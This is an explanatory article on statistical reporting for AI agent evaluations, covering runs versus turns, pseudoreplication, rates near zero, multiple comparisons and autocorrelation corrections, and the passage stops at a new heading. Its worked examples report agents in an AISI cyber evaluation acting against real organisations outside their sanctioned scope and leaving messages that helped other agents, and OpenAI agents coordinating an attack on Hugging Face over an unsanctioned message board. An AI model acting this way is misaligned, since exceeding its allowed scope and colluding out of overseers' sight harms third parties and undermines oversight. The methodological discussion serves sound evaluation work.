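# Reporting statistics for agent evaluations with few runs: units of analysis, endpoints near zero and multiple comparisons

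## Arms, runs, turns and endpoints in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as issuing a command, opening a web page or sending a message, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. Evaluators give agents a task and log everything they do. Many of these studies compare conditions, such as two models, or one model with and without a safety instruction, and many have five or fewer complete executions per condition. Ten executions may still produce thousands of recorded actions, and the conclusion can depend on which of those records the analyst counts as separate pieces of evidence.

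### An invented example

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a written notice keeps a coding agent inside its project folder. The company asks the agent to fix failing tests in a code repository. A settings file in the repository contains the password to the live customer database, which the agent does not need for the task. The study has two *arms*, or conditions. In the "plain" arm, the agent receives ordinary instructions. In the "notice" arm, it also receives a paragraph that forbids any action outside the project folder. The company starts the agent five times in each arm, always from a fresh copy of the repository. Each of these ten complete executions is a *run*. Each run has 40 *turns*, which are single steps such as a tool call or a message, so the study has 10 runs and 400 turns.

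An *endpoint* is a measured result on which the company compares the arms. Before the first run, the company writes down its *primary endpoint*, the one result that will decide the study's main question. Here, that is whether the agent logs in to the customer database at any point in the run. The logs also record other results, such as the turns in which the agent ran a command outside the folder, the questions it asked the user, the tests it repaired and the minutes it took. Comparing the arms on any of these is a *secondary comparison*, whether or not it was planned.

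The agent logs in to the database in one plain run and in no notice run. Commands outside the folder are more frequent:

| Turns with a command outside the folder | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arm | 24 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 of 200 |
| Notice arm | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 200 |

Published studies use different terms for these things. A run, in the sense used here, may be called a rollout, trajectory, episode or trial, and some authors use "run" for one pass of an agent over a whole benchmark of several hundred tasks.

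### P-values, confidence intervals and power

One group of five runs had 30 of these turns and the other had 12, a difference of 18. If the notice had no effect, the labels on the runs would be arbitrary, and every division of the ten runs into two groups of five would have been equally likely. The totals differ by 18 or more in 222 of the 252 possible divisions, so the *p-value* is 222/252, or 0.88. It is this high because one run had 24 of these turns, and whichever group includes that run usually has a much higher total.

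Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define a p-value as the probability of a test statistic (here the gap between the totals) at least as large as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation holds, including the assumption of no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. The p-value is not the probability that the notice has no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misreading and related ones widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

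A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range of true values with which the data are reasonably compatible. One database login in five plain runs is an observed rate of 20 per cent, and the usual exact method gives an interval of 0.5 to 72 per cent. The "95 per cent" describes the method, which over many valid applications produces intervals that contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Arawjo (2026) observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that developers who plot error bars mostly plot one standard error on each side. In large samples, such a bar is about half as wide as a 95 per cent interval and contains the true value about 68 per cent of the time.

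*Power* is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Suppose the agent truly logs in to the database in 60 per cent of plain runs and 20 per cent of notice runs, a large effect. With five runs per arm and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, the company would detect the effect about 14 per cent of the time. It would need between twenty and thirty runs per arm to reach the usual 80 per cent.

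All three quantities depend on the number of independent observations. Two observations are independent if, once the arm is known, the outcome of one does not help predict the other. For a rate *p* estimated from *n* independent observations, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many observations. If the 20 per cent had come from 40 logins in 200 runs, the interval would have been only about 15 to 26 per cent. A smaller standard error also lowers the p-value for a given gap between arms and raises the power. Logging the same ten runs in more detail does not increase the number of independent observations.

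### Why runs are few and turns are many

Each run costs money, and evaluators tend to spend it on more tasks before repeats. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a little under two dollars per run. Yet most of the benchmarks that *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) drew from that leaderboard record a single trial per task. One task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, cost between $0.08 and $32 there, depending on the model and the software around it. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, another set of software tasks, at more than $2,200 with the most expensive model it compared.

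Repeating runs multiplies these costs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that three passes for every combination of benchmark, agent and method would cost about $7,500. The study repeated all eight baseline settings and nine of the 24 combinations that tested a new method, and ran the other 15 only once. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which proposes harder agent benchmarks, cites the cost of model access as the reason for running no additional seeds (repeats with fresh randomness).

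Time is a second constraint. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents manage a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages per run. Most runs consumed around 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took five to ten hours. Each model had five runs, or up to 10,000 messages in total. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by using parallel machines, but somebody still has to check what the agents did. They found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and they discarded all results from one agent design after the logs showed that test data had leaked into it. Their logs held 2.5 billion tokens, far too many for people to read unaided, so they used a language model to help.

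With so few repeats, many authors report only a score. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, that published point estimates without formal intervals or significance tests. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), studies in robotics and other physical settings report variance rarely or inconsistently. The paper's examples include studies with one to three attempts per task.

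The habit extends well beyond agents. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share that used a test may be lower, since this figure includes papers that gave only uncertainty estimates. The sample ends in 2024, before many current agent benchmarks appeared, and excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A single reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement on the 46 that two reviewers read was moderate. The figure is therefore approximate, but these limitations are unlikely to explain why it is so low.

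### Turns counted as if they were runs

The software company's analyst could ignore the runs and compare 30 of 200 turns (15 per cent) with 12 of 200 (6 per cent). An ordinary test of two proportions then gives a p-value of about 0.003, whereas shuffling whole runs gave 0.88 with the same counts. The p-value is so low only because the test treats all 400 turns as independent observations, which makes the standard error for each arm about 6.3 (√40) times smaller than it would be with five observations.

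The table shows why the premise fails. One run supplied 24 of the 30 turns in the plain arm. Perhaps the agent could not find a configuration file at turn 6 and kept searching for it elsewhere on the machine, so every later turn started from a record full of such searches. Real agents behave similarly. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that repeated attempts at the same coding task diverge early, often within the first few per cent of tokens, and that small early differences grow into different strategies. In the vending-machine study, the best-scoring model sold 1,560 items per run on average but none in its worst run, where the hundreds of messages all belong to one failure.

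Ecologists call this error *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as using inferential statistics to test for a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. He found it in 27 per cent of the 176 field experiments he examined, and in 48 per cent of those that applied inferential statistics.

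Two of his categories fit agent logs closely. In temporal pseudoreplication, the researcher treats successive samples from one unit as separate units, as an analyst might do with the turns of a single run. In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the experiment has real replicates, but the researcher pools their data, which discards the information on how much they differ. The company's analyst did this by pooling the five runs in each arm.

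In an example from Hurlbert, a researcher splits a field into two halves, sprays one with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, and counts beetles in many small samples from each half. The halves already differed before spraying, with 52 beetles per square metre in one and 50 in the other. With three samples per half, the probability of finding a false "herbicide effect" is 6 per cent; with 30 it is 16 per cent, and with 300 it is 88 per cent. If the researcher instead assigns the treatment at random to many separate plots, the probability stays at 5 per cent however many plots there are. An evaluator who compares one long run per arm has the same problem as the researcher with two half-fields, and longer runs make a false positive more likely.

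Extra measurements within a unit are still useful because they make the estimate of that unit's value more precise. Hurlbert advised reducing each unit to one number, usually its mean, and testing those numbers. More elaborate methods estimate how much independent information the turns carry, expressed as an effective sample size. Hurlbert accepted unreplicated experiments when replication is impossible or very expensive, but he objected to significance tests that make them look more rigorous than they are. Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the concept of pseudoreplication grows out of misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Even if that objection holds in field biology, an analyst who enters 24 turns of one derailed run as 24 independent events will still get a p-value that is far too small.

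Even when the run is the unit of analysis, runs may not be independent. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on detecting agent failures, includes 660 runs from 165 tasks, each attempted by four agent models. The four attempts at a hard task tend to fail together, so *CatchBench* adjusts its intervals, which would have been too narrow if the 660 runs had been treated as independent.

### A nearly empty primary endpoint and a dozen others

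On the primary endpoint, the company has one login without the notice and none with it, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1. It would be a mistake to report either that the notice stopped the logins or that it makes no difference. Five notice runs without a login are compatible with a true rate as high as 52 per cent. As Greenland and colleagues point out, a large p-value often means only that the data cannot discriminate between competing hypotheses. *RevengeBench* (2026), in which agents infer the hidden strategies of game-playing programs, is similarly cautious about its five runs of one model. It calls five a small sample, cites work that favours about 30, and treats the tests on individual cells of its results as descriptive.

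When the primary result is thin, an analyst is more tempted to search the rest of the log. Suppose the company's analyst makes twelve secondary comparisons. If the notice affected none of them and they were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Now suppose that the agent asked the user more questions in the notice arm, with a p-value of 0.03. If a summary reported only this comparison, next to a sentence about how the notice makes the agent more cautious, it would look like the discovery of a mechanism. But the p-value is calculated on the assumption that nobody picked the comparison because its p-value was small. Statisticians can correct for the number of tests if the analyst discloses it. For now, the difference in questions is *exploratory*. It suggests a hypothesis, which the company could test by making the number of questions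 the primary endpoint of a new set of runs.

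## Nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs: counting actions or counting runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which some agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had asked the agents to solve a challenge inside a cyber range, a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

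Two of the seven models in the evaluation took all 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

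The two counts are easy to confuse. Willison (2026) quotes a sentence from AISI's technical report that gives 19 instances across 122 attempts. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16 per cent, but only ten of the 122 runs, or 8 per cent, contained an unsanctioned action. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the 19 actions and the 17 by Mythos 5 but no number of runs.

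### The same comparison by actions and by runs

Mythos 5 took about 0.40 unsanctioned actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.06, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The shares of runs with at least one unsanctioned action, 21 per cent and 3 per cent, have nearly the same ratio. Counting runs instead of actions therefore barely changes the ratio, but it changes the p-value a lot. AISI's post contains no significance test, so the p-values below are calculated from its counts.

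Mythos 5 had 43 of the two models' 78 runs. If the 19 actions were independent and the models did not differ, each action would have a 43/78, or 55 per cent, chance of coming from Mythos 5. The probability of a split at least as unlikely as 17 to 2 would then be about 0.002. An analyst who instead counts runs with at least one unsanctioned action compares 9 of 43 with 1 of 35. Fisher's exact test, which a later section explains, then gives about 0.02, ten times as high.

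The number of actions also depends on how a reviewer divides behavior into actions. If AISI had logged each action as two steps, the split would have been 34 to 4 and the p-value about 0.00001, although the number of affected runs would still have been ten.

AISI warns that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted as a comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), seven of the 19 actions occurred in a single run. A blog comment is a weak source, but if the figure is correct, it shows how much one run can matter, because the other eight affected Mythos 5 runs had ten actions between them.

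The analyst can then shuffle the 78 runs between the two models, keeping each run's actions together, as in the invented example of the coding agent. In 6 to 8 per cent of these shuffles, the gap in actions per run is at least as large as the observed one, with the exact figure depending on how the ten actions divide among the eight runs. The same 19 actions therefore give a p-value of 0.002 if the analyst treats them as independent, and 0.06 to 0.08 if the analyst shuffles whole runs.

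### Why 0.02 is still too low

Fisher's test requires independent runs, and some of these runs influenced others. AISI reports that one agent left public messages telling other agents on the same challenge how to reuse what it had left behind, and that later agents found and used this material. AISI's post does not give the number of runs involved, but even a few would matter. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of scope did so only because of what an earlier agent had left, excluding them makes the comparison 7 of 43 against 1 of 35 and raises the p-value to 0.07. Excluding three such runs raises it to 0.12.

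The comparison was also chosen after the results were known. AISI had designed the exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, and unsanctioned actions became an endpoint only after its security team noticed unusual data traffic. Seven models form 21 possible pairs, and this pair stands out because these two models had all the events. An analyst could instead compare Mythos 5 with the other six models combined, which gives 9 of 43 against 1 of 79 and a p-value of 0.0003. Nobody specified either comparison in advance, so neither p-value has its usual meaning.

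The figures also mix two test environments. Each model's runs may have been split differently between the old range and the new one, and AISI's post does not break down the counts by range. In a number of runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt, so the agent wrongly believed that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. If a quarter of the runs with a faulty prompt led to an unsanctioned action for either model, and no other runs did, then 36 faulty-prompt runs for Mythos 5 and four for GPT-5.6 Sol would produce exactly nine affected runs against one, with no difference between the models. That division is extreme, and AISI reports that in some runs the agent went out of scope even with correct instructions. But we would still need a table of runs by model, range and prompt to tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

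AISI concludes only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and does not rank the models. It observed few events under very specific conditions, with the developers' cyber filters off and internet access deliberately on, and says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. One well-documented run is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, so dependence between runs does not matter for that claim. The higher count for Mythos 5 is a reason to test the two models again, on one range and with separate runs.

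### Three rates and the questions they answer

The 21 per cent for Mythos 5 is a *run-level rate*, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred at least once. An analyst with complete logs could calculate two other rates. The *mean of per-run rates* is the average, across runs, of the share of turns with the behaviour, so every run has equal weight. The *turn-level rate* is the number of turns with the behaviour divided by the number of turns in the arm, so longer runs have more weight.

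In the invented study of the coding agent, every run had 40 turns, so the last two rates are equal within each arm, at 15 per cent in the plain arm and 6 per cent in the notice arm. But the run-level rate is 80 per cent in both arms, because four of the five runs in each contain at least one command outside the project folder. A report could present the notice as useless or as a large improvement, depending on which rate it used.

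The turn-level rate and the mean of per-run rates can differ when runs vary in length. Suppose the first plain run, in which 24 of 40 turns had a command outside the folder, had instead lasted 120 turns at the same rate, with 72 such turns.

| Rate | Question | Plain arm, all runs 40 turns | Plain arm, first run 120 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-level rate | How likely is a run to contain the behaviour at all? | 80% | 80% |
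| Mean of per-run rates | What share of its turns does an average run spend on the behaviour? | 15% | 15% |
| Turn-level rate | What share of all logged turns shows the behaviour? | 15% | 28% |

A company that cannot tolerate even one login to the customer database needs the run-level rate. A team planning how many commands people will have to review needs the turn-level rate, because long runs give reviewers more commands to check. The mean of per-run rates suits a comparison of how agents usually work, because it keeps one very long run from dominating. A turn-level rate is legitimate, but a test on it must adjust for dependence between turns, which the next section covers. AISI's post gives no turn counts, so readers can calculate only the run-level rate.

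### The effect of run length

A run-level rate tends to rise with the length of the runs. Suppose a behaviour has the same probability *p* on every turn and the turns are independent. The probability that a run of *T* turns never shows the behaviour is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and the run-level rate is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

At *p* = 0.01, this is 18 per cent for 20 turns, 33 per cent for 40 turns and 63 per cent for 100 turns. An agent that works for 100 turns would look more than three times as prone to the behaviour as one that stops after 20, even though the two are equally likely to show it on any single turn.

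The run-level rate can mislead when the arms differ in run length. A weak model that stops early may have a lower rate than one that keeps going. A safeguard that ends runs sooner will also lower the rate, which may be a real benefit to users but does not mean that the agent has become less likely to take an unsanctioned action at each step. In AISI's evaluation, the timeline of the most serious case, which Willison reproduces, covers 34.5 hours. AISI also stopped all runs within an hour of the security alert, so runs that started late had less time to go out of scope.

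The formula holds only for independent turns with a constant *p*, conditions that agent logs seldom meet. Suppose that four runs in five never show the behaviour and that the fifth shows it on 5 per cent of its turns. The average over all turns is again 1 per cent, but the run-level rate is now 13 per cent for 20 turns and 20 per cent for 100 turns, and it can never exceed 20 per cent. The formula is therefore not a reliable way to predict the run-level rate at 100 turns from a rate measured at 20. It is safer to give all arms the same turn limit, or to report the share of runs affected by turn 20, turn 50 and turn 100, with the number of runs still active at each point.

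### A run-level endpoint in a corruption simulation

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) used a run-level endpoint in a study with far more transcript segments than runs. They gave agents the roles of public institutions, such as a parliament, a central bank or a court, and had them interact under one of three stylised systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. A separate language model then judged the transcripts in 28,112 segments of roughly equal length. The main comparison covers six models under the three systems, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination and 180 runs overall.

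Their broadest endpoint, "governance failure", is either present or absent in a run. It is present if, for at least one segment, the judge detects corruption, rates its severity at 2 or more out of 5, states a confidence of at least 70 out of 100, and gives a weighted score of at least 3.0 out of 5. A narrower endpoint counts only eight categories of direct abuse, such as bribery and extortion. The narrowest also requires a severity of at least 4.

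The paper gives two reasons for counting runs. First, a segment-level rate depends on how long the segments are and where their boundaries fall, both of which the researcher sets. If a boundary cuts through one bribe, for instance, the judge may flag two segments. Second, the study was meant to find out whether an episode of simulated government contained any failure of integrity, which a run-level rate measures directly.

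For GPT-5 mini, governance failure occurred in 7 of 8 communist runs, 3 of 10 socialist runs and 9 of 12 federal runs. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the counts were 4, 1 and 8 out of 10. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government influences the outcome more than the model does, except where a model fails in nearly every run. With about ten runs per combination, the data support some parts of this claim better than others. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005 for federal against socialist runs but 0.30 for communist against socialist runs. Vedanta and Kumaraguru call their inferences descriptive and advise calculating uncertainty from runs, not segments.

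Their endpoint is still sensitive to run length, as they acknowledge. The federal system has 28 agents, the socialist 23 and the communist 21, and more agents may produce a longer transcript, which gives the judge more segments in which to find a failure. The number of agents cannot explain the whole pattern, because the communist system has the fewest agents but a much higher rate than the socialist one for GPT-5 mini. But transcripts may also differ in length for other reasons, and the run-level rates do not correct for this.

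The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flagged one innocent segment in a thousand, a run of 150 segments without any corruption would have a 14 per cent chance of counting as a failure. Vedanta and Kumaraguru compared their judge with human raters on 200 segments. The raters agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge caught 74 per cent of the segments that the raters considered corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer from this that their rates are slightly too low. That inference is sound for the share of corrupt segments, but it need not hold for runs. A single false alarm can turn a clean run into a failure, while a missed segment often makes no difference because one other flagged segment is enough for the run to count as a failure.

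### Interacting agents as one unit

Each run of the corruption simulation contains more than twenty agents. They respond to one another and to a shared course of events, so the whole group counts as one observation of how its system of government works. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) state the rule in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*: "Runs and rooms are the units for treatment comparisons."

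In their game, 50 agents choose between two roads each round, and a road becomes slower as more agents use it. In one condition, a daily message names the road that was less crowded the day before. In another, the message also warns that many drivers may switch to that road. The core experiment had four conditions with ten runs each, so its 118,000 decisions came from only 40 runs. After the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents used the same road, and the typical travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. When nearly all 50 agents choose alike, their choices provide little more information about how the model responds to the message than one agent's choice would.

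The study therefore matched runs with the same starting conditions and compared ten pairs. In all ten, the warning made the roads more unequal and reduced switching between them, which gave a p-value of 0.0039 after correcting for testing two claims. Ten pairs were enough because the effect was large and consistent, with travel time rising by 27 to 32 minutes in every pair.

The second half of the study shows that even a group may be too small a unit of analysis. Ezaki and colleagues placed 240 people in 24 rooms of 20 seats, with agents in 5, 10 or 15 of the seats. The rooms formed eight blocks, each with one room of every composition. In all eight blocks, the roads became more unequal as the number of agents increased, and the p-value was again 0.0039, assuming the blocks were independent. But some blocks shared a recruitment period. When Ezaki and colleagues combined such blocks in two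 different ways, the p-value rose to 0.0625 and 0.25, even though every block still showed the same trend. Those were the lowest p-values possible with so few independent groups, even though the human players faced 9,360 decisions.

Ferrel (2026), in *HBEE*, simulated an organisation of 100 agents in which one agent could be a hidden insider. Ferrel pre-registered the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The study had five conditions with 20 runs each, and 95 of the 100 runs were valid. One run produces about 9,950 logged agent steps but contributes only one number to the main test, the count of other agents that suspect the insider or, in the control runs, one randomly chosen innocent agent. The test compares 40 insiders with 20 innocent agents. The 40 insiders come from two conditions that use the same 20 seeds, and the seed determines which agent is the insider. If runs with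 the same seed resemble each other, the 40 insiders amount to fewer than 40 independent observations.

Agents sometimes form a group even when the evaluator intends them to work separately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack and was published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

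Suppose, for illustration, that 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 of them had joined the attack. An analyst could report that 58 per cent took part, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 56 to 61 per cent. That interval would be valid only if each agent had decided independently of the others. But an agent that finds an attack already under way there faces a different choice from the agent that proposed it, and each agent's decision may influence hundreds of others. The 58 per cent would accurately describe participation within that one group, but the incident provides only one observation for estimating how often such a group would mount an attack.

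Comparisons between models within the group need the same care. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt is chief scientist, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of all the group's activity. That share depends on how many of the agents used the model and how long they were active, so it is not comparable with the 1 in 35 runs in which the same model went out of scope at AISI. To estimate how often groups of agents behave this way, researchers would need many groups, each started separately and unable to communicate with the others.

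## 11,639 turns in 202 conversations: adjusting for dependence between turns

Some research questions concern single turns, such as which features of a chatbot's reply are associated with manipulation. Answering them requires turn-level data and a test that allows for dependence between turns. In the preprint *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tried to measure how many findings hold only if this dependence is ignored. The data are 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude). They contain 11,639 turn pairs, each consisting of a user's message and the reply. The conversations range from 11 to 507 pairs, with a median of about 36.

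A language model gave each pair three yes-or-no labels, including whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl calculated 66 metrics for the pairs, such as how much the meaning of the text had changed since the previous pair, and correlated the metrics with the labels. When Schessl treated all pairs as independent, 81 associations were significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. Only 47 remained significant after Schessl adjusted for dependence between pairs in the same conversation. Schessl writes in the preprint's subtitle that the other 34, or 42 per cent, "may be spurious".

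### Metrics that carry earlier turns with them

The lag-1 *autocorrelation* of a metric is the correlation between each value and the value one turn earlier. At 0, the previous value doesn't help predict the current one, and near 1 the metric hardly changes from turn to turn. Schessl's averages over conversations range from 0.057 for the movement in meaning to 0.928 for running totals. Much of this difference comes from how the metrics are calculated. A running total includes every earlier turn, and a rolling average over 20 turns shares 19 of its 20 values with the next average.

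To convert autocorrelation into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, Schessl uses a formula from the oceanographer Dudley Chelton:

*n*ₑ = *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ),

where *n* is the number of turn pairs and ρ the lag-1 autocorrelation. For a running total with ρ = 0.928, the 11,639 pairs shrink to about 435.

The preprint gives the example of a conversation of 200 pairs in which a metric with ρ = 0.8 has a correlation of *r* = 0.15 with a label. The usual test statistic, *t* = *r*√((*n* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)), is 2.14, with a p-value of 0.034. Adjusting for dependence reduces the effective number of pairs to 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22. With *n* = 22, the same correlation gives *t* = 0.68 and a p-value of 0.51, which is little evidence that it differs from zero.

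Schessl adds a second check, a *bootstrap* of whole conversations. The computer draws 202 conversations at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this 2,000 times. Schessl counts an association as confirmed only if both methods give a p-value below 0.05.

A finding can still hold after correction for high autocorrelation. When Schessl smoothed one metric over time, its correlation with the label rose from 0.08 to 0.16 and its autocorrelation rose from 0.06 to 0.70. The uncorrected 95 per cent interval for the smoothed metric, 0.142 to 0.178, is far too narrow, but the corrected interval, 0.118 to 0.202, also excludes zero.

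### Why 42 per cent is not the share of false findings

A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the correlation is zero. The preprint's conclusion nevertheless calls the 42 per cent "artifacts", and its hold-out data contradict that claim.

Schessl set aside 50 conversations and searched for associations in the other 152, where 44 associations passed the stricter test and 30 were significant only in the pooled analysis. In the 50 hold-out conversations, 25 of the 44 (57 per cent) and 9 of the 30 (30 per cent) were significant in the same direction under the stricter test. If all 30 had been false, chance would have produced about one such result. The nine are not independent confirmations, because many metrics are variants of one another and the hold-out conversations come from the same small group of users. Even so, the 30 are probably not all spurious.

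The gap between 57 and 30 per cent shows that associations which pass the stricter test are more likely to recur. But any stricter threshold favours larger effects, which replicate more often, so the gap may not be due to autocorrelation. In the preprint's breakdown for the manipulation label, where 27 of 44 associations passed, failures were more common among families of metrics with low autocorrelation. Schessl reports a failure rate of 14 per cent for three "memoryless" families and 33 per cent for seven others, but this comparison leaves out two families with low autocorrelation. If they are included, 9 of the 20 associations from families with an average autocorrelation of 0.21 or less failed (45 per cent), compared with 8 of the 24 from families at 0.35 or more (33 per cent). All three associations based on rolling averages passed, despite an autocorrelation of 0.91.

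Schessl also looked at 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that, according to the preprint, report tests on pooled turns. Of these, 26 neither reported autocorrelation nor corrected for it. The other four modeled the order of turns, two of them only partly, but did not adjust their significance tests for clustering. The preprint describes no search procedure, and its list includes a survey article and several dataset papers, so 26 out of 30 is a poor estimate of the rate in the field. The list does show that the omission is easy to find in well-known work.

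### A correlation depends on the autocorrelation of both series

Chelton's formula, as Schessl applies it, uses only the metric's autocorrelation, which gives the right effective sample size for the average of one series. But a correlation involves two series, and its chance variation grows when both change slowly, because two unrelated slow series can drift together for long stretches. If the label changes at random from turn to turn, a slowly changing metric cannot move with it for long.

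Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace the two-series version to a 1935 paper by the statistician M. S. Bartlett. For series in which each value depends directly only on the one before, it is

*n*ₑ = *n*(1 − ρₓρᵧ)/(1 + ρₓρᵧ),

where ρₓ and ρᵧ are the two autocorrelations. For other patterns of dependence, Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, give a more general formula that multiplies the two autocorrelations at every time lag and adds up the products. Here is Schessl's example again, with Bartlett's formula and different assumptions about the label:

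| Autocorrelation of the label | Effective observations out of 200 | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.51 |

The published p-value of 0.51 is therefore correct only if the label almost never changes. The preprint does not report the autocorrelation of its labels. Even when both series change equally slowly, the one-series formula corrects about twice as much as it should. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) calculates that an autocorrelation of 0.9 in both series inflates the variance of their correlation by a factor of 9.5, whereas the one-series formula implies a factor of 19.

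By Bartlett's formula, a pooled test of a metric with an autocorrelation of 0.928 would give near 5 per cent false positives if the labels were randomly generated, because independent random labels have an autocorrelation of zero. Schessl argues instead that the correction does not depend on the labels and that the rate would be about 70 per cent. Brain scans support Bartlett's formula, in which the correction depends on the autocorrelation of both series. Afyouni and colleagues correlated activity in a brain region of one person with activity in 114 regions of a different person, where any relationship must be due to chance. Without a correction, 40 of the 114 correlations were significant, and with their two-series correction only three were. The correction changed very little for a region whose activity had almost no autocorrelation.

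Some of Schessl's 34 associations may therefore have failed only because the formula overcorrected. The bootstrap reflects both series, but an association had to pass both checks, and the preprint lists only the higher of the two p-values. Schessl has since revised the abstract, which now describes a two-series correction and gives different figures. The numbers here are from the first version.

### From 320 turns to 36 effective observations

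Autocorrelation describes how much neighbouring turns resemble each other. Turns can also resemble all other turns in their run, however far apart, because some runs go well from the start and others go badly. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this resemblance within runs as the share of total variance that lies between runs. It is 0 if runs differ only by chance and 1 if all turns within a run are identical.

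When every turn of a run belongs to the same arm, the ICC determines how much the variance of the arm's average exceeds its value for independent turns. This factor is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC,

where *m* is the number of turns per run. Take 8 runs of 40 turns with an ICC of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, and the 320 turns are worth 320/8.8, or about 36, independent observations. A standard error that ignores the clustering is too small by a factor of √8.8, or about 3.

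Lengthening the runs adds few effective observations. Eight runs of 40 turns yield about 36, and eight runs of 400 turns would yield 39.6. The limit for eight runs of any length is 8/0.2 = 40. Doubling the number of 40-turn runs to 16 would double the effective observations from 36 to 73. A result based on 36 effective observations from eight runs is also less reliable than one based on 36 separate runs, because the analyst has to estimate the variation between runs from only eight of them.

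That estimate can be unstable. In the plain arm of the invented coding-agent study, one run had 24 of the 30 turns with an outside command. A standard estimate of the ICC for that arm is 0.44, which leaves about 11 effective observations out of 200. Without that run, the estimate drops to almost zero. An analyst with five runs should therefore try several plausible ICC values instead of relying on one estimate.

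The bootstrap treats the 202 conversations as independent, but they come from Schessl's five users, and a user's habits persist across conversations. If one user writes long messages and also likes to provoke the chatbot, long messages and manipulation will occur together in that user's conversations, whether or not the two are related for anyone else. By the same formula, with about 40 conversations per user, an ICC of only 0.05 between conversations of the same user would reduce the effective number of conversations from 202 to about 68. An uneven split between users would reduce it further. The hold-out set doesn't guard against this, because the same users' habits would recur in it.

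### Repeated answers to the same prompt

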